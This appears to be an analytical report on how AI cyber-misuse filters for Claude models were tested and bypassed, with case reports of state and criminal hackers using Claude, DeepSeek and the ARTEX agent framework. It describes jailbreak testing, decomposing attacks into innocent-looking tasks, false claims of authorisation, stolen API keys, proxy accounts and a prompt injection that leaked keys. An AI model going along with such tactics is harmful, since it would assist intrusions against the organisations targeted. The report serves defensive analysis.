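The two middle categories cause most of the difficulty. A security tester with the owner's permission to break into a system may send exactly the same request as a criminal without it, and the classifier cannot detect which sender has permission.

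Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin catches more harmful requests. It also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, because someone who gets only slightly past the classifier mostly gets answers to the harmless requests within the margin.

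Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that Claude Fable 5 refused even to read blog posts related to security. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, said that asking for "secure code" set off its safety filter. At launch, the model's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That figure also includes the filters for biology, chemistry and distillation.

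Most of the people a filter interrupts will be innocent, because attackers are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and the filter interrupts 3% of sessions. It would then interrupt 300 of those 10,000 sessions, and at least 299 of them would belong to people who meant no harm. These figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any realistic share of attackers.

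Biological misuse seems easier to filter than other kinds of misuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that jailbreaks for other kinds were often much easier to find. AISI suggests that a field with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without hindering ordinary users.

Anthropic's experience fits this explanation. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August change to the model's biology filter cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Users were expected to notice the difference mainly in everyday questions, such as those about symptoms and lab results. A question about a blood test is fairly easy to tell from one about making a weapon, but finding a software flaw is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it.

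### The tests before launch

For its tests, Anthropic wrote attack tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, building ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed one, the likely reason was the filter rather than a lack of skill. Some testers attacked Fable 5 itself, and others attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with nearly the same filter. AISI and an unnamed outside partner tested the final version of the filter with their own methods.

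| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some steps of longer attacks; no reliable way to complete a long attack |
| Public contest with rewards | Opus 4.8 with a similar filter | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
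| Private contest with rewards | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with a similar filter | Five days to adapt one method, and about five more looking for a universal jailbreak | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with a similar filter | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
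| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers |

Anthropic concluded that breaking the filter is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". AISI's result supports this for complete attacks but not for single questions, because AISI needed only a few hours to get answers about finding and exploiting flaws. AISI warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long its attacks took, since it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It was still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model.

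The two contests may make the filter look stronger than it is. Anthropic admits that participants could not automate their attacks through its programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the filter blocked them. A real attacker could do both. The private contest was also small. Even if one submission in 667 succeeded on average, 2,000 in a row would still fail about one time in 20.

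Anthropic's automated attacker was less restricted, because it could go back and try again after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its usual filter, but only 5% with Fable 5. That is a large improvement, although many of the tasks were simple. Anthropic said it had not yet seen anyone jailbreak its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit makes this a little less reassuring, because it got past a very similar filter on Opus 4.8.

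The filter did best against people who relied on known methods. None of the 30 public jailbreaks worked, so an amateur who copied one from the internet would probably have failed. Experts who built something new made progress within hours or days. Anthropic had expected this, having designed the filter to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". After that, security depends on how quickly Anthropic finds and blocks the jailbreak.

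### The 40-fold rise in effort

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compares how long AISI's experts needed to jailbreak two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI doesn't name the models or their makers.

The comparison is about biological misuse, which AISI calls one of the most heavily defended fields. AISI saw much less progress in other fields, so the figure isn't evidence that cyber filters became 40 times stronger. The experts also broke the first model with a weakness that was already public, but had to invent a universal jailbreak for the second. Part of the difference therefore comes from having to invent a method instead of looking one up.

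Seven hours is still less than one working day for a state service with skilled staff. AISI expects a novice to need far longer. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then, and these produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

More capable models do not automatically have better filters. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, meaning capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). AISI attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. A competitor in a hurry could release an equally capable model with a much weaker filter.

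### What happens when attackers keep trying

A filter that stops 99% of attempts sounds nearly perfect, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a chance p of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, the results are:

| Attacker's situation | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
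| One account, banned after 3 attempts | 3 | 3% |
| One account, never banned | 100 | 63% |
| 50 accounts, each banned after 3 attempts | 150 | 78% |

Bans therefore help a great deal against someone with one account but much less against someone who can get 50. A developer can strengthen the filter without changing the classifier by checking identities, which makes each new account harder to get.

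Real attempts, however, are not independent. Suppose the 1% means that one attacker in 100 knows a trick that always works and the rest know nothing useful. Retrying would not help the other 99, so the chance of success would stay at 1% after any number of attempts. In practice, attackers also learn from each refusal, which raises their chances, while developers use failed attempts to improve the filter. A developer that notices a shared payment card or similar wording may close all 50 accounts at once.

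In the public contest, two of about 100,000 attempts led to a jailbreak, a rate of 0.002%, though the rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 35,000 for an even chance of success, or about 350 hours at the contestants' pace. AISI's experts got answers to single questions in a few hours, so an average over many contestants is weak evidence of what the best attackers can do.

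An attacker also usually needs more than one answer from the model, because an attack involves finding a flaw, writing an exploit, gaining control of a machine and moving on to others. Suppose an attack needs ten separate answers, the filter blocks 99% of independent attempts at each, and the attacker can try 100 times per answer. The chance of getting all ten is only about 1%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because the same method gets all ten answers.

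The access a jailbreak provides also depends on how long it lasts. If a team needs five days to find each one and the developer closes it two days later, the team has access for two days in every seven, or 29% of the time. If each jailbreak goes unnoticed for 30 days, the team has access 86% of the time. A state service that uses its jailbreak sparingly could therefore benefit more than a criminal group that sends thousands of requests.

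### A severity score for jailbreaks

The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic calculates the level by adding up scores for four properties:

| Property | Scores low if | Scores high if |
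|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

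A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Anthropic can't lower the calculated level, but it can raise it, for example if someone has used a narrow jailbreak to find a serious new flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have scored high, but the capability gain from finding it today is zero because every scanner already detects it.

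If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, Amazon's technique would score CJS-0. But the score depends heavily on which flaws the testers choose and on who assigns it, since a developer with a product to sell has a reason to find that a jailbreak adds little.

The discoverability score also has a weakness. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports privately scores low, which is reasonable if nobody else has it, but the developer cannot know whether an intelligence service found the same method and kept it secret.

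### How the filters changed after July 2026

After the June order, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report possible jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

By September, Anthropic had loosened the filter in one important way. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, says that every user may now ask the model to look for flaws in source code. The filter still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

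This works well for a company's private software but less well for open-source software, whose code attackers can download too. There, the filter is now mainly meant to keep users from turning a flaw into an exploit. In July, Anthropic still wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. It seems to have given up that goal for source code, even though Fable 5.1 is more capable. Any customer may now ask for help finding flaws in source code, which made up much of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June.

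The change reduced false alarms. Some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interruptions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1 still blocks more harmless work than Claude Opus 5, a less capable Anthropic model, because Anthropic keeps a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1.

The loosening does not seem to have made exploits easier to get. In Anthropic's own test, an automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, but got no complete exploit from it alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

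In four sessions, Trajectory Labs produced a working exploit by combining material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a weaker model. Anthropic points out that the weaker model supplied the critical steps and expects that such models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, but it doesn't report testing this. The sessions show that any filter on a single model is limited because the developer cannot see what a user does with the answers elsewhere.

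Without its filter, the new model accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, so its refusal training is slightly weaker in this respect. This makes the classifiers more important, because falsely claiming permission is an obvious tactic for an attacker.

Anthropic wrote in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim than its 30 June statement that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. A universal jailbreak known only to a few trusted testers would score low on discoverability, so it might not count as critical. The September statement therefore doesn't rule out that someone has found a universal jailbreak since June.

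### Why filters fail once the weights are public

A person who runs an open-weight model faces no classifiers, records or bans, so they can retry without limit. The only safeguard that comes with the weights is refusal training, and AISI found that people can remove it cheaply with basic techniques.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, with its refusal training intact, refused most requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The US government's testers downloaded the model's weights and ran them on their own servers, as an attacker might. They began with 30 such requests. Public jailbreaks helped little, and even the most effective one tended to make the answers less detailed.

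The testers then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks from the same V8 benchmark on which Fable 5's filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts. It never refused, although each task could last up to 300 turns. Its training seems to make it respond more to a stated harmful purpose than to the task itself. Its refusals would therefore mostly stop attackers who state such a purpose, which they don't need to do.

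CAISI treats these results as a lower limit on how easily people can misuse the model, because the tests used only prompts and left the refusal training in place.

Developers could leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that filters have less to protect. AISI has seen early evidence that this can work, but it is unclear how precisely developers can remove harmful skills while keeping useful ones. This approach also can't help with models that are already public.

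## Case reports: what hostile actors used and how they got it

Anthropic's outside testers spent days looking for a way past the filter on Claude Fable 5. The hackers in published case reports mostly took easier routes, by lying to an older model about who they were, using another customer's account, or choosing a Chinese model that refuses fewer requests.

### GTG-1002: espionage with Claude Code

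In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude write and run programs, to break into organisations' networks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company blames a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

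The group wrote software that divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a server, testing a password or sorting stolen data. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and Claude didn't see the whole plan. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting into the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

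Most of the group's tools were ordinary free ones that security testers use. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so its operators had to check its results.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's monitoring, but only after the group had got into several networks. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them and alerted victims and the authorities. The group had got past the model's refusal training with a simple lie. Anthropic doesn't say how the group obtained its accounts, the step that an export control or identity check would have to prevent.

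### Spies and ordinary Claude models in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-20006, had a Russian-speaking operator and chose targets that would interest the Russian state. Anthropic says its findings fit public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, an espionage group.

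Security products often recognise malware because somebody has seen it before. GTG-20006 had AI agents test its malware against these products and rewrite whatever they detected until it got past them. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. It also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to send guests' traffic to its own servers, from which it tried to infect their phones and computers. A state service could do all of this without AI, but Claude let the group do it faster.

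Another group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. They had Claude reverse-engineer the software of network devices, guess where flaws might be, write exploits and test them on copies in a lab. One such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic classes the operation as espionage but names no government sponsor.

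These groups used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable than Mythos. Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos, which is some evidence that the stronger filter and vetted access kept attackers away. But Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the period, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detected. The cases also show that hackers can do serious harm with weaker models. According to Anthropic, the attacks mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and the attackers used AI to do the work.

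### Stolen keys

A company that builds Claude into its own app gets an API key, a string of characters that the app sends with each request so that Anthropic knows whom to charge. Anyone who copies the key can use Claude at that company's expense.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, searched for AI keys. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for keys and passwords that programmers had left inside. The affiliates also took AI keys from companies they broke into, and used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another break-in, they went from a single stolen developer login to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

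In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, using only stolen keys. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude helped write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites.

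Anthropic argues that AI now lets one activist work like a professional team. That seems plausible, though it's hard to know how skilled this activist was before using AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

Stolen keys get past an identity check because they belong to real customers. If a Russian criminal uses an American company's key, the developer sees an American customer, so an export control based on nationality does not help either. Asking customers how they plan to use a model may not help much. SiliconANGLE describes a May attack, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an intruder gained administrator rights in an organisation's cloud account. The intruder then submitted the form explaining the intended use of an AI model, got access, and sent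 nearly 200,000 requests.

### Resellers and proxies

Proxy services sell people access that Anthropic's regional rules deny them. According to Anthropic, these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, then route customers' requests through those accounts and through stolen keys. One network of 5,380 accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan, carried requests for the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts.

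Those two companies wanted Claude's answers for distillation and weren't hacking anyone. But Anthropic says hackers buy stolen keys from brokers who also supply fraudulent resellers. An attacker with 50 accounts has a good chance of outlasting bans, as the arithmetic on repeated attempts showed. Somebody who rents part of a proxy network could have many more.

Buyers in this market can't be sure what they are getting. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also installed software that stole customers' Claude logins, which it sold to other resellers. Fraud like this probably makes resold access less attractive to amateurs, who would struggle to tell a real seller from a fake one.

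### Leaks from vetted access and theft of weights

A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The hacker, who had previously stolen from hotel booking and financial technology platforms, hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system processed. The system disclosed the company's API keys for several AI providers. The hacker then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days.

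Anthropic says every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed and the hacker never broke into Anthropic's own systems. The case still shows a weakness of vetted access, because attackers can target the outside companies that test a model or build products on it, and some of those may have much weaker security than the developer.

In June, US officials were reported to fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. By September, Anthropic had seen no hacking with Mythos and no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. These findings make a leak less likely but don't rule one out, because approved users search for software flaws all day, and an intruder doing the same work through a partner's login could be hard to notice.

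None of these cases involved stolen weights. State services have a strong reason to steal them, because nobody can cancel a stolen copy the way they can cancel an API key. In a report on threats to technology companies, CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored intrusions to groups linked to China, though its published summary doesn't mention weight theft. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because a thief could run the copied model privately and the developer might never find out.

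### ARTEX and the Chinese open-weight models

In 2026, a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX, a free program for automated trial attacks. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes ARTEX as a harness that gives a model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. Users choose the model, which can come from Anthropic, OpenAI or many other suppliers.

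On 17 October 2026 a Chinese group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, an AI penetration-testing platform, mainly with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Within 11 days the group had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) lists foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 US organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy among the targets. A human operator gave ARTEX's agents instructions in Chinese. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

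CrowdStrike said the hackers had compromised about 140 of the targets, but this includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. It confirmed that at nine organisations the hackers went on to install a backdoor, try passwords and explore the network.

The campaign was still active when CrowdStrike published its findings. ARTEX's author had withdrawn the code because of the misuse, but others kept circulating copies. It is unclear whether Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's online service, where the company could have banned the group's accounts, or ran the model on its own computers.

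Microsoft reported another Chinese campaign with ARTEX that month, by a group it calls Storm-0940. The group attacked hundreds of organisations and broke into ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). In several cases the hackers gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. Microsoft didn't name the model and said only that ARTEX "can use any AI model", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026).

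Storm-0940 got into ConnectWise's customers with stolen credentials that belonged to ConnectWise's own apps. AI speed alone did not get the group very far. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that all of its more than 151,000 automated password guesses failed. Nobody has publicly explained how the group stole the credentials, but once it had them, automation let it try customer after customer within seconds. The security company Huntress counted more than 300 customer systems where a sign-in succeeded.

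Criminals have used ARTEX too. Google's threat researchers say they have seen several groups use it since late August, including extortion gangs. In late September and early October, a hacker used it to steal data from South Korean banks. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the hacker is a Chinese speaker who wanted money. At least nine banks were reportedly targeted, and one, Shinhan, said the theft affected about 25,000 customers (The Business Times, *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, 2026). The hacker's identity and the full extent of the theft remain unconfirmed (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026).

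This hacker used models from several developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's v4.1-flash. The hacker ran extra sessions in Claude Code using the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, from the US developer xAI. CrowdStrike also says that the hacker asked Claude where to sell the stolen data, but Claude Code can run other companies' models, so it isn't clear that a Claude model answered.

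### Have filters pushed attackers to open models?

Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, thinks weak filters are a large part of DeepSeek's appeal to Chinese hackers. He says in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that they want Western models but find those models' filters much harder to get past. TeamT5 found that a state-linked group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits, and that another, Teleboyi, used it to map a company's internet addresses. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email with a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek.

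TeamT5 had recorded no attack with Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and thinks hackers find it too expensive to run. If so, a filter that makes an American model harder to use may also lead some of them to settle for a weaker one, even if they could eventually get past the filter.

TeamT5 says that a group called Slime22 used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. The security company CyCraft found that, during an attack on a Western think tank, a small Chinese business selling hacking software asked ChatGPT for help decrypting an employee's Signal messages.

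About a week after Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some simply told it they wanted to protect their company from password guessing. Others got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said criminals could use GLM-5.2 instead of buying stolen keys and jailbreaks from one another.

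Forum discussions show that hackers are interested, but they aren't evidence of attacks. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described these discussions to Axios, also said that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found wasn't very good, and that hackers' skill in using AI lagged behind their ambitions. Nobody in the cases here traced a banned user of an American model to a later attack with an open one. It is a reasonable guess that filters push attackers towards open models, based mainly on Li's account of what hackers prefer.

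Although anyone could download a capable Chinese model for free in 2026, hackers were still stealing Claude API keys, and one attacked about 30 companies trying to get an unreleased Claude model. Stolen access saved the hackers the cost of servers, but they probably also thought Claude was better.

### Which models attackers used, and who could see it

The table lists 15 attackers reported since September 2025. One is Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group that used AI to improve a public exploit, according to Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026).

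| Attacker | Main model | Access | What ended it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State-linked or espionage** | | | | |
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Accounts of unknown origin; false story | Bans | Anthropic |
| GTG-20006 | Claude | Not stated | Anthropic's intervention | Anthropic |
| GTG-10007 | Claude | Not stated | Bans | Anthropic |
| Slime22 | Claude, through Claude Code | Not stated | Not stated | TeamT5 |
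| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek | Open-weight model or its service | Still active in late October | CrowdStrike |
| Grimfengxi, Huapi, Teleboyi | DeepSeek (probable for Huapi) | Open-weight model or its service | Not stated | TeamT5 |
| Storm-0940 | Unknown | Unknown | ConnectWise shut down services | Microsoft |
| Earth Krahang | Unknown | Unknown | Not stated | Trend Micro |
| **Criminals and other private actors** | | | | |
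| ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude | Own accounts and stolen keys | Bans | Anthropic |
| GTG-50020 | Claude | Own and stolen keys | Anthropic's intervention | Anthropic |
| French-speaking activist | Claude | Stolen keys | Anthropic's intervention | Anthropic |
| Seller of hacking software | ChatGPT | Not stated | Not stated | CyCraft |
| South Korean bank hacker | DeepSeek | Open-weight model or its service | Not stated | CrowdStrike |

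In eight of the 15 cases, the attackers mainly used a filtered American model. In five they used a Chinese open-weight one, and in two the model is unknown. But six of the eight American cases come from Anthropic, which sees only the use of its own models. Security companies and Microsoft reported the other nine cases, of which five involved open-weight models and two American ones. However, all nine attackers were Chinese or probably Chinese, and they may be more likely than a Brazilian or Russian gang to choose a Chinese model. These counts therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all attackers use either kind of model.

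Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, says that in July 2026 DeepSeek secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, particularly those from people using DeepSeek through coding tools such as Claude Code. If so, some hackers who thought they were using DeepSeek may have been getting help from Claude.

Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record with any provider. Suppose 100 attackers use a hosted model and 100 run an open one. If the hosted model's developer detects half of the first group, and investigators find proof of AI use for only 5% of the second, the public record will contain 50 hosted-model cases and 5 open-model cases, though equal numbers of attackers used each. In two real cases, investigators relied partly on luck, finding evidence that a careful attacker would not have left. CrowdStrike found the Korean bank hacker's session histories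 in folders left open on the internet, and CyCraft's evidence came from a public shared drive.

The largest published count, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers only Claude users, drawing on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. On Anthropic's risk scale, the share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The study includes only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

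CrowdStrike's count has risen faster. It saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over. ARTEX had only recently become available, so attacks probably did increase, but investigators had also learned to recognize its traces. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and Anthropic wants to show that its monitoring works. Anthropic disrupted every case in its September report, but the report could not include cases that Anthropic missed.

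## Comparative testing: how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Hackers who kept stealing access to Claude in 2026 probably thought it was better than the free Chinese models. Testers have tried to measure how much better closed models are, usually as a lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. A perfect barrier around the closed model could delay an attacker by at most this lag, and by less if the attacker has a quicker route to the capability.

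### How testers turn scores into months

Testers give an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks and look for the earlier closed model that scored about the same. The open model's lag is the number of months between the two releases.

Often no closed model has the same score as the open model being tested. Suppose the best closed model scored 40 in January, a new one scored 60 in April, and an open model scores 50 in August. A tester could put the lag at seven months, because the open model has passed the January model, or at four months, because it hasn't caught up with the April one. Drawing a straight line between the two closed models gives five and a half months. All three answers are defensible, and they differ most when closed models have just made a big jump.

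The tasks also have to be hard enough that the two models don't both score near the maximum, which would hide the lag. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that when Mythos Preview came out, no public test of exploit-writing was difficult enough for it. Academic researchers have since published two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the UK AI Security Institute's first estimate of the lag. It covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, that looked likely to be the strongest open-weight models when they were released.

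Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw, breaking a cipher or working out what a compiled program does. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI graded 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for someone with more than ten. Each model also made 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

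On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and this held at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

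V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than that range suggests. It scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking, so it trailed the leading models there by more than seven months. The evidence that the gap has narrowed since 2025 comes from only two new models. AISI gives less weight to its network results because it has few simulated networks. The short tasks provide little evidence about expert work because only 8 of them are at the top level.

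GLM-5.2 needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7 of the 32-step attack. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. If it lost track, a person or a better harness might get it past that step, and the lag would be shorter for a skilled attacker.

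The open models were also cheaper at their makers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token attack on the network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

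One attack with Opus 4.6 costs about as much as 71 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. An attacker who rents servers to run V4-Pro's weights privately would pay a different price.

### CAISI's index and the test of Kimi K3

The US government's testers combine several tests into one score. They assume that each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and that the model's chance of success is

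p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The testers choose the values of capability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results, then rescale capability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model succeeds at a task half the time, a model 400 points above it would succeed about 91% of the time.

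This method can compare models that took partly different tests. However, it treats hacking as a single ability, so a model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's four months on short tasks. Its general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the leading closed models of the time:

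| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploits for browser flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for 16 achievements, starting with reaching the flawed code and making it crash. The top achievement is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

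UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives its ExploitBench score as 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. That score includes partial credit, which matters a good deal here because Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. An attacker who needs a finished exploit would therefore find Kimi K3 much further behind the leading models than its score suggests.

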